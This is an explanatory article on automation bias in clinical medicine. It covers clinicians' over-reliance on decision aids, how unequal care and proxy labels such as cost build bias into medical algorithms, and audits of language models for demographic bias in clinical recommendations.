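# Automation bias in medicine: why clinicians over-trust algorithmic decisions and what training can do about it

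## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. In medicine, the recommendation comes from a decision aid, which is any software that gives a clinician a score, alert, classification, diagnosis or treatment suggestion. One of the oldest is built into electrocardiograph machines, which print a suggested diagnosis beside the heart tracing. A doctor is supposed to check the diagnosis.

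A computer diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing taken at a primary care clinic in southern Sweden. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and is often treated with anticoagulants (drugs against clotting). It has no P waves, the small bumps that come before normal heartbeats, but this tracing showed small P waves before most beats. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, re-examined six months of such computer diagnoses from the region and found that 89 of 988 were wrong. Patient records included the doctor's own reading for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those the doctor had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. The problem also occurs outside Sweden. *Rhythmic chaos* (2017), a case report from the *Singapore Medical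 Journal*, describes three more computer misdiagnoses and notes that cardiologists often receive referrals based on such errors.

### The errors and their names

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the doctors did in those 36 cases. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a prescriber overlooks an excessive dose because no warning appeared.

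Researchers do not quite agree on how much a person must have known to commit a commission error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the subject, the psychologist Linda Skitka counts both people who follow a directive without checking it and those who follow it despite contrary indications. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the term only to clinicians who already have the contradictory information. A doctor who signs off a printed diagnosis without looking at the tracing makes a commission error only under Skitka's definition.

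PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse whose error meets both definitions. The prescriber had ordered Dilantin, a drug against seizures, but the screen of the dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the correct handwritten entry in the medication record, and followed the screen. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. Cases as clear as this are rare, because records and experiments usually show what a clinician decided but seldom what she noticed. Skitka's wider definition is therefore easier to measure.

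Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Checking a very reliable system less often than a poor one is sensible and doesn't by itself count as complacency. Complacency can go on for months before it does any damage, since a clinician who has stopped checking makes no error until the system does. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a fault when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is nearly over. Automation bias and complacency overlap, and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put both into one model.

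Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A clinician with calibrated reliance accepts advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) calls this "appropriate reliance" and notes that under-reliance is discussed less but is the more common failure in some settings. All three terms describe what a clinician did with the advice, whatever the reason. A clinician may accept a wrong diagnosis because the computer produced it, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. Both count as over-reliance, but only the first is automation bias, which is hard to measure mainly because the two are hard to tell apart.

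### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea comes from aviation. By the 1990s computers in airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and the industry had promoted them largely as a cure for human error. Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Skitka suspected that the computers also caused a new kind of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues trace these errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that pilots rely on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

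Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message from the crew-alerting system. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Professionals' reports of their own caution are evidently poor evidence of how they will act, so later researchers have had good reason to observe decisions instead. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

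Skitka's own laboratory study used a design that carries over to medicine. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task on a computer, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons in response to certain events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced the events. Across 100 events the aid failed to announce six, and on six other occasions it issued a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could always work out the right response from the screen.

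Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Yet they scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

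The omission result is the stronger of the two, because both groups faced identical events and only one group had the aid. Skitka had no such comparison for the false directives. A student without an aid receives no directives to obey, so the figure of 3.92 has no baseline. Medical studies can include one, since a doctor can call a rhythm atrial fibrillation with or without a machine's suggestion, and researchers can count how often she does so in each condition.

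Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research across several fields with a focus on healthcare. They found that most studies reported better overall performance with decision aids, but that the new errors the aids could introduce often went unrecognised. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, typically diagnosis, when the advice is complicated to check. This corrected an assumption from aviation that the bias occurs only when people are multitasking. They also found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

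### What different aids ask of the user

How hard the checking is depends on the kind of aid.

A risk score is a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. Clinicians can seldom recompute it, so to judge it they need to know what went into it, which event it predicts and over what period, and whether their patient resembles the people whose records the developers used. Image-reading software marks or classifies a scan, a photograph or a slide. The image is on the same screen as the advice, so a clinician with enough skill can check one against the other.

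When a prescribing system interrupts a prescriber to warn of an interaction between two drugs, she must decide whether the warning applies to her patient. She must also keep looking for interactions when no warning appears. If she misses one because the system didn't warn her, she has made an omission error.

Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and answer in prose. Their output takes the most work to check, because one answer may contain a dozen separate claims about the patient and the medical literature, and a clinician would need to look up each one. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultations, argues that users easily overlook confabulations, the plausible but invented statements that LLMs sometimes produce, and predicts both commission and omission errors. One of its examples is a model's advice to start HIV treatment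 too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

The consequences of an unchecked error also vary with how a tool is used. Bjelogrlic and colleagues order clinical uses by how deeply they are involved in care: a chatbot that informs patients, a tool that summarises documents for the clinician, triage, diagnosis, and treatment recommendation. There are several chances for someone to notice a bad summary, but there may be only one to notice a bad treatment recommendation.

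### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The Swedish records cannot show how many of the 36 doctors would have diagnosed atrial fibrillation without the machine. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the false diagnoses were hard to detect, including the one on the tracing with visible P waves. Separating the influence of the machine's advice from the difficulty of the case requires an experiment.

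Most such experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases instead of real patients. The researchers collect cases whose correct answers they know, attach advice to each one, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. They often invent the decision aid so that they can choose which cases it gets wrong. Then they count the clinicians' correct decisions.

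In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and diagnosed each as a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. A panel of three doctors had determined the correct diagnoses using pressure tests and clinical data. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities from a supposed AI system. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities so that they favoured the correct diagnosis on 18 photographs and a wrong one on three.

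The most informative comparison is between decisions made with wrong advice and unaided decisions on the same cases. If accuracy is lower with the advice and nothing else changed between the two conditions, the advice caused the drop. In the eardrum study, accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 41% to 25%, while accuracy on all 21 rose from 64% to 75%.

Some experiments have no unaided condition and compare clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received right advice. This shows how far decisions follow the advice, but not whether wrong advice left anyone worse off than no advice, because the gap in accuracy combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The comparison is even weaker when the right and wrong advice are given on different cases. With AI support, Hedman and colleagues' participants were right on 83% of the photographs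 with correct advice and 25% of those with incorrect advice, a gap of 58 points. Without support, the gap between the same two groups of photographs was already 26 points, because the three with incorrect advice were harder.

People who are shown every case twice can change their minds on the second look, with or without an aid. A crossover design avoids this problem. In a trial by Tsai and colleagues, summarised by Lindow and colleagues, one group of hospital residents read one set of ECGs alone and a second, equally difficult set with the computer's interpretation, while another group did the reverse. Each set had both aided and unaided readers, and nobody read the same ECG twice.

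The way researchers design the invented aid also affects the size of the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The review cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to purported AI advice and not to a deployed tool. An aid in daily use may err far less often than 12 times in 40, or its users may already have lost confidence in it.

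### Four outcomes, and what an average leaves out

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it. Suppose a clinician must decide whether a disease is present in each of 100 cases, with an aid that is right in 80 of them. Without the aid, she is right in 60 of those 80 cases and 15 of the other 20, or 75% of each group. With the aid, she is right in 72 of the 80 (90%) and 9 of the 20 (45%).

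| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts** | 72 correct decisions | 11 errors (over-reliance) |
| **Clinician rejects** | 8 errors (under-reliance) | 9 correct decisions |

Her total rises from 75 to 81, but her errors on the 20 cases where the aid is wrong also rise, from 5 to 11. Had she kept her unaided accuracy on those 20 cases, her total would have been 87. A hospital that looked only at the total would call the aid a success and miss her over-reliance on it.

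The table shows 11 cases of over-reliance, but she would have made errors on 5 of them without the advice. The advice therefore caused a net increase of 6 errors, which is the better estimate of automation bias.

The total also depends on how often the aid is wrong, which in an experiment is the researcher's decision. Right advice raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the aid is right on a share *a* of cases, her overall accuracy changes by 15*a* − 30(1 − *a*) points. That comes to a gain of 6 when *a* is 0.8, nothing when *a* is two thirds, and a loss of 3 when *a* is 0.6. The same clinician with the same habits would look better or worse off depending on where the hospital installed the software. (In practice she might grow warier of an aid that failed so often, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

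The four outcomes leave out the clinician's opinion before she saw the advice. Hedman and colleagues recorded it, which gives eight patterns instead of four. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants started with the right diagnosis 322 times and abandoned it 174 times (54%). The aid did not cause all of these changes, since participants also dropped a right diagnosis 9% of the time on the other 18 photographs, where the aid agreed with it. The study had no group that looked twice without advice, so there is no clean way to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

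Hedman and colleagues summarize the wrong-advice cases with an index, the number of correct diagnoses abandoned divided by the number kept, which was 174/148, or about 1.2. They treat values above 1 as a sign that the aid misled people, but an index of 1 already means that people abandoned half of their correct diagnoses. For physicians with eleven or more years of experience the index was 0.9, so they abandoned slightly less than half, and their accuracy on those three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. It therefore does not follow from the index, as they conclude, that wrong suggestions did not mislead these physicians.

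## How bias enters medical decisions and medical models, and why it is hard to see

In the eardrum study, a researcher chose which three photographs would come with wrong advice. Nobody chooses a decision aid's errors in daily use, but they still don't affect all patients equally. Algorithmic bias is a systematic error in a model's output, often larger for some groups of patients than for others. Much of it begins with clinicians, because developers train medical models largely on records of what clinicians did.

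### How unequal care turns into data

No test measures pain, so a doctor must judge it from what the patient says and does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews American research in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities received less pain treatment than non-Hispanic White patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. Research on sex is less consistent, but in one emergency-department study where women and men reported similar pain, 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid (a strong painkiller).

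A developer who later collects such a department's records will find the prescriptions but no record of the untreated pain. Testing and referral leave similar gaps. If a doctor never orders the scan that would have shown a tumour, the patient's record looks like that of someone without a tumour. More generally, Vicente and Matute (2023) point out in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that a model trained on past medical decisions will inherit any systematic mistake in them.

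### Why clinicians seldom notice

A doctor who treats one group worse than another usually can't tell that she is doing so, even if she is conscientious and would want to know.

One reason a doctor may not see her own bias is that she treats too few patients. Suppose she prescribes opioids at exactly the rates above and treats 20 women and 20 men. On average, she will give opioids to 9 women and 11 men. But in about three in ten such samples, at least as many women as men will get the drug by chance. The 40 patients will also differ in injury, age and history, so each decision will seem to have its own explanation.

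A clinician never learns what would have happened if she had decided differently. If she sends a patient home without a scan and the patient recovers, the decision looks right, and it may have been. But it would look just as right if the patient had spent a week in avoidable pain before recovering.

Missed diagnoses are the hardest errors to learn from. A negative test shows a doctor that she was wrong to suspect a disease, but if she fails to suspect a disease the patient has, she orders no test. The patient may later go to another hospital, or die at home, without the doctor hearing of it. Missed diagnoses can also make a bias look justified, because a doctor who tests one group less will find less disease in it and will then seem to have good reason to test it less.

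A large database solves only the problem of small sample size. It doesn't record the decisions doctors didn't make or the diagnoses they missed, so a model trained on it has the same gaps.

### When cost stands in for illness

Hospital databases do not record how much care a patient needs, so developers train models to predict a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large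 academic hospital, together with the data behind them.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race, unlike some older formulas for kidney function. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received a prompt to consider enrolling them.

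The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients with a median score later had costs of $5,147, and White patients had costs of $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

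Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that the relationship between doctor and patient also matters. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. Black patients also had less specialist treatment and surgery but more emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their care often came late.

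The test for bias that Obermeyer and colleagues use can be written with *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome. The score is unbiased for *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. If *Y* is cost, the two sides are roughly equal. If *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, the left side is larger. As long as spending differs between equally ill patients, a score that predicts cost accurately must understate the needs of the group that receives less.

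To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could see information from patients' records, so they could have corrected some of this, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.83). Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures don't reflect the doctors' judgement alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation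 for responsible AI in healthcare* offers one explanation in its case study, which suggests that doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
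|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and comparing the models' overall performance would not have shown which one to choose. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

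After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The bias was fairly simple to fix once its cause was known, but finding the cause required access to the algorithm's inputs and label, which outside researchers seldom get.

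*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Checklists have limits, and the field still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models already in use, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*.

### Other routes into a model

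The diagnoses used to train a model can be wrong for many patients, even when they are for the disease the model is meant to detect. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how clinicians underdiagnosed lung disease in Black patients. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn to underdiagnose Black patients too, and a developer who tested it against the same records would count its missed diagnoses as correct.

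Skin images have a similar problem because the dermatologists who label them for training are themselves less accurate on darker skin, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026). Developers who think they are predicting the same thing can also label it differently. One may define sepsis by billing codes and another by the doctor's notes or the drugs the patient received, and each definition produces a different model.

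Bias can enter through the information a model uses as well as through its label. The bias checklist describes a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict stroke. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are signs that a person sees doctors often. A patient who rarely sees a doctor would tend to get a lower predicted risk, regardless of the condition of her arteries.

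Some measurements are wrong before they reach the record. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a study in which the device failed to detect low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that uses the reading as an input will underestimate how ill some Black patients are, and more data from the same device will not help. A doctor who checks the model's advice against the oximeter will not catch the error either, because both depend on the same faulty reading.

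Models that read images can also learn shortcuts. During training, a model picks up whatever separates images of ill patients from the rest, which may have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department. If the portable images look slightly different, a model could score well by recognising the machine. It would miss a seriously ill patient who walked into the radiology department. Testing the model on more images from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there.

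Moving a model to a different population causes another kind of error. A model developed on patients at a specialist hospital may have poor calibration in primary care, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not match how often the disease occurs there. Abdelqader and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed, did badly in an outside test at one large academic centre. It missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

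A model can also be inaccurate for a group because the training data contain few of its members. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a small group contributes little to the total. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of dermatology models that were trained mostly on light skin and do worse on darker skin. When developers test such a model, the small group also contributes little to its average accuracy.

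### How an average hides a group

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. A decision aid detects the disease in 92% of group A and 70% of group B. These percentages are its sensitivity in each group, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identifies.

| | Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
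| **Group B** | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 898 | 102 | 89.8% |

Group B has a tenth of the patients but 30 of the 102 missed cases, so a group B patient is almost four times as likely to be missed as a group A patient. A buyer who saw only the overall figure of 89.8% would have no reason to worry, because it is only about two points below the figure for group A.

Suppose a clinician sees 50 patients with this disease a year, 45 from group A and 5 from group B. On average, the aid will miss 3.6 patients in group A and 1.5 in group B. Most of the misses she comes across will be in group A, so the aid will, if anything, look worse for group A.

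Comparing miss rates would not help her much with only five group B patients a year. In 53% of years the aid would miss no more than one of them. If it worked as well for group B as for group A, it would still miss at least one in 34% of years, so she can learn almost nothing from a single miss. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, she would need about 35 group B patients, or seven years of practice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The hospital may well have replaced the software by then. The calculation also assumes that she hears about every miss, which she won't for the reasons above.

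A hospital that pools its records has a much better chance of noticing the bias. Among 100 group B patients, it would find 30 misses where it expected 8. But it has to record which group each patient belongs to and calculate sensitivity separately for each group. It also needs a way to find the disease that doesn't depend on the aid, or the missed patients won't be counted.

### Tests of large language models

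LLMs can absorb bias from their training text, and unlike the care-management algorithm, they have no single label to inspect. But a researcher can present the same case to a model many times, change only the patient's race or income, and compare the answers. This experiment is almost impossible with doctors because they would remember the case.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine LLMs for a paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models occasionally changed their decisions even though the clinical details were identical. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Income doesn't justify this difference,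 but the results don't show which patients received the wrong recommendation, since some of the extra scans may have been unnecessary.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 flagged the patient for mental-health screening in every case, whatever had brought the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

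Other tests of recent models have found smaller differences that vary from one model to the next. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. Labels for race or sex changed some recommendations from all three, but the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between one answer category and the next. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse outlook than White patients and Asian patients a slightly better one. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found that the direction and size of the bias also depended on the model and the task. One of them, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women.

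The wording of a prompt can also affect bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three LLMs on 286 cases, each in eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before answering, there were none, though smaller differences could have remained undetected. The prompts did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have had no reason to choose the fairer prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise treats accuracy and stability across demographic labels as separate properties that need separate tests.

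The most careful evidence against racial bias in language models comes from Young and Matthews. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, on the kind of pain decisions where human bias is well documented. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, and the prompt either stated these traits or implied them through a name. They compared every other patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were all equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

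The findings on opioids are less reassuring. The smaller study used only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a gap as large as the 11-point one between men and women in the emergency-department study. Neither study was preregistered, and no clinician reviewed the six cases.

Young and Matthews also show how easily researchers running such an experiment can mistake random variation for bias. LLMs often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Ministral-3, one model they tested, changed its decision about strong opioids in 16% of pairs of identical prompts, a rate they call the noise floor. It changed its decision in about 19% of pairs when the patient's name also differed. A researcher who reported only the second figure might have attributed all of it to race and sex. Young and Matthews cite audits of emergency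 triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, and a separate study that found noise floors between 2.5% and 23.7% in clinical agents. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that random variation could account for the smaller effects, though probably not the largest.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) turned off random sampling to prevent answers from varying between runs. This may not be enough, because Young and Matthews cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set to give the same answer every time.

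The choice of names can also mislead. When names were the only cue, the model Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the study might have reported a bias against White men.

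These results are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues because the studies tested different things. Young and Matthews varied patients' race and sex in decisions about pain, while Omar and colleagues also varied income and sexuality and asked about scans and mental-health assessments. Social circumstances also mattered in a triage study that Young and Matthews review, where homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have reduced racial bias more than other kinds, but nobody has shown this by running both sets of tests on the same models.

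The differences between models were much larger than those between patients. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Some of that gap may come from differences in software and prompt format, but a hospital that changes its model or settings could still change its patients' treatment considerably. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing every configuration that a hospital uses.

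## Why a computed result looks impartial

A hospital tests a model for bias only if somebody there suspects it could be biased. People are quicker to suspect a colleague than a computer, because a computer cannot dislike a patient or get tired late in a shift. False impartiality is the mistaken belief that a result is neutral or fair because a machine or formula produced it. Some computed results are fair, and a doctor who has evidence of that can reasonably trust them, but the use of a computer is not itself evidence of fairness.

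### Rules in place of judgement

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison wrote about mechanical objectivity, the ideal of results free of personal judgement. In scientific illustration, for example, nineteenth-century scientists came to prefer photographs to drawings because an artist chooses what to show. The historian Theodore Porter found a similar ideal in accounting, where fixed methods let people rely on a figure without having to trust whoever calculated it.

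Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, describes the ideal of mechanical objectivity as the impersonal application of standard rules. Computers suit this ideal well because they follow a rule every time without the self-discipline a person would need. Expressing the result as a number strengthens the impression that nobody's opinion went into it. The ideal also has advantages for patients. If a formula sets the order of a waiting list, nobody can move up by being charming or knowing the surgeon.

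Psychologists study a related belief, the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines perform better than humans. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys with a total of 1,129 people to develop a scale for measuring it. The words people associated with machines fell into six groups, labelled expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. The stereotype therefore includes fairness, but also some less flattering qualities. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive version of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise, from a negative one, that they can't make nuanced judgements.

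People differ in how strongly they hold the belief. Penn State described an experiment on whether people would give private information to a travel agent that was either a machine or a human. The type of agent made no difference for participants who did not hold the belief.

### Consistent, automatic and still unfair

Most scoring software always produces the same output from the same inputs, and nobody can alter the result at the moment of use. People tend to mistake this consistency and lack of discretion for fairness, which in the simplest sense means that patients with equal needs receive equal treatment.

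Suppose a hospital's software orders oxygen for every patient whose pulse oximeter reads below 92%. A White patient and a Black patient arrive, both with a true blood oxygen of 90%. The oximeter reads 90% for the White patient and 93% for the Black patient, because such devices more often miss low oxygen in Black patients. The software orders oxygen only for the White patient. It would do the same tomorrow, and no staff member influenced the decision, but two equally ill patients received different treatment.

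The software treated equal readings equally, which is all that consistency requires. Removing discretion made matters worse, since a nurse who saw the second patient struggling to breathe might have ignored the reading. Schenk makes the same distinction with the example of an algorithm designed to predict reoffending, which could follow its rules perfectly and still discriminate by race or fail to predict reoffending at all.

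### The choices inside a score

Developers exercise a great deal of judgement before anyone uses their software. Imagine a team building an aid that decides which patients with chest pain need urgent tests. The team has to make at least five choices:

- **The target.** The aid could predict a heart attack within a month, death within a year, or benefit from treatment. These would select different patients.
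- **The label.** If the target is a heart attack, the team must choose what counts as one in the records, such as a billing code or a blood test. A convenient label can be a poor substitute, as when a model predicts cost in place of illness.
- **The data.** Records from one hospital describe the people who reached that hospital and the tests its doctors ordered.
- **The threshold.** The team must decide how high the risk has to be before the aid recommends tests.
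- **The relative cost of errors.** A lower threshold means fewer missed heart attacks and more unnecessary tests.

The last two choices are really one, and a little algebra shows how they are linked. Let *p* be a patient's probability of a heart attack, and suppose that missing one is *k* times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. Skipping the tests has an expected cost of *kp*, and ordering them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Testing is the better choice when *kp* > 1 − *p*, or

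*p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

A testing threshold of 10% risk implies that a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a threshold of 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. A team that picks 10% because it is a round number has made that judgment even if nobody discussed it. A patient might well disagree, but if the screen shows only "low risk", neither she nor her doctor can see the judgment behind it.

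### The race coefficient in the kidney formula

For more than twenty years, American doctors used a formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of White patients with the same blood test result. The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this rate directly is slow and expensive, because staff must infuse a substance into the patient and time how quickly the kidneys remove it. Laboratories therefore estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

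Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, describe how race entered the equations used to estimate kidney function. In 1999 researchers developed an equation from 1,628 patients with kidney disease whose filtration they had measured directly. Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients with the same measured filtration, age and sex, so the equation multiplied every Black patient's estimate by 1.21. A second equation, developed in 2009 from a larger set of studies, reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

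The effect was largest near the thresholds doctors use for decisions. In the United States, patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to about 20. Suppose a Black patient's estimate is 18 before the race adjustment. Multiplying by 1.159 gives 20.9, so she does not yet qualify. Her unadjusted estimate has to fall to 17.3 before she does, and she may lose months or years of waiting time in the meantime. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* lists other likely consequences, including missed early disease, late referral to specialists, and the use of drugs that can damage the kidneys.

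Removing only the multiplier from the 2009 equation would lower the average estimate for Black American adults from 102.8 to 88.1, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. Another 981,038 people would then count as having chronic kidney disease, raising the proportion of Black adults with that diagnosis from 5.8% to 10.4%.

The coefficient looked like part of a measurement because it came from a statistical analysis of real measurements, the estimate had the same unit as a measured filtration rate, and the calculation was the same for every patient recorded as Black. Black Enterprise's *Restorative Justice Effort Addresses Long Delays In Kidney Transplants For Black Patients* (2026) reports that such equations are so deeply embedded in medical software that many doctors may not realise how often they affect care. The 1999 equation also looked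 like an improvement. Its predecessor was based on data from 249 men, and many specialists thought that including Black patients and women had made the new one more equitable.

The analysis still involved many human decisions. Staff on the 1999 study assigned patients' ethnicity by skin colour, and the researchers counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as White. They justified the race term by claiming that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Mohottige and colleagues found that the studies cited for this claim had serious flaws, such as convenience samples and unvalidated ways of assessing muscle. The kidney equations did not account for muscle mass. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* notes that body composition does not fully explain the difference in creatinine.

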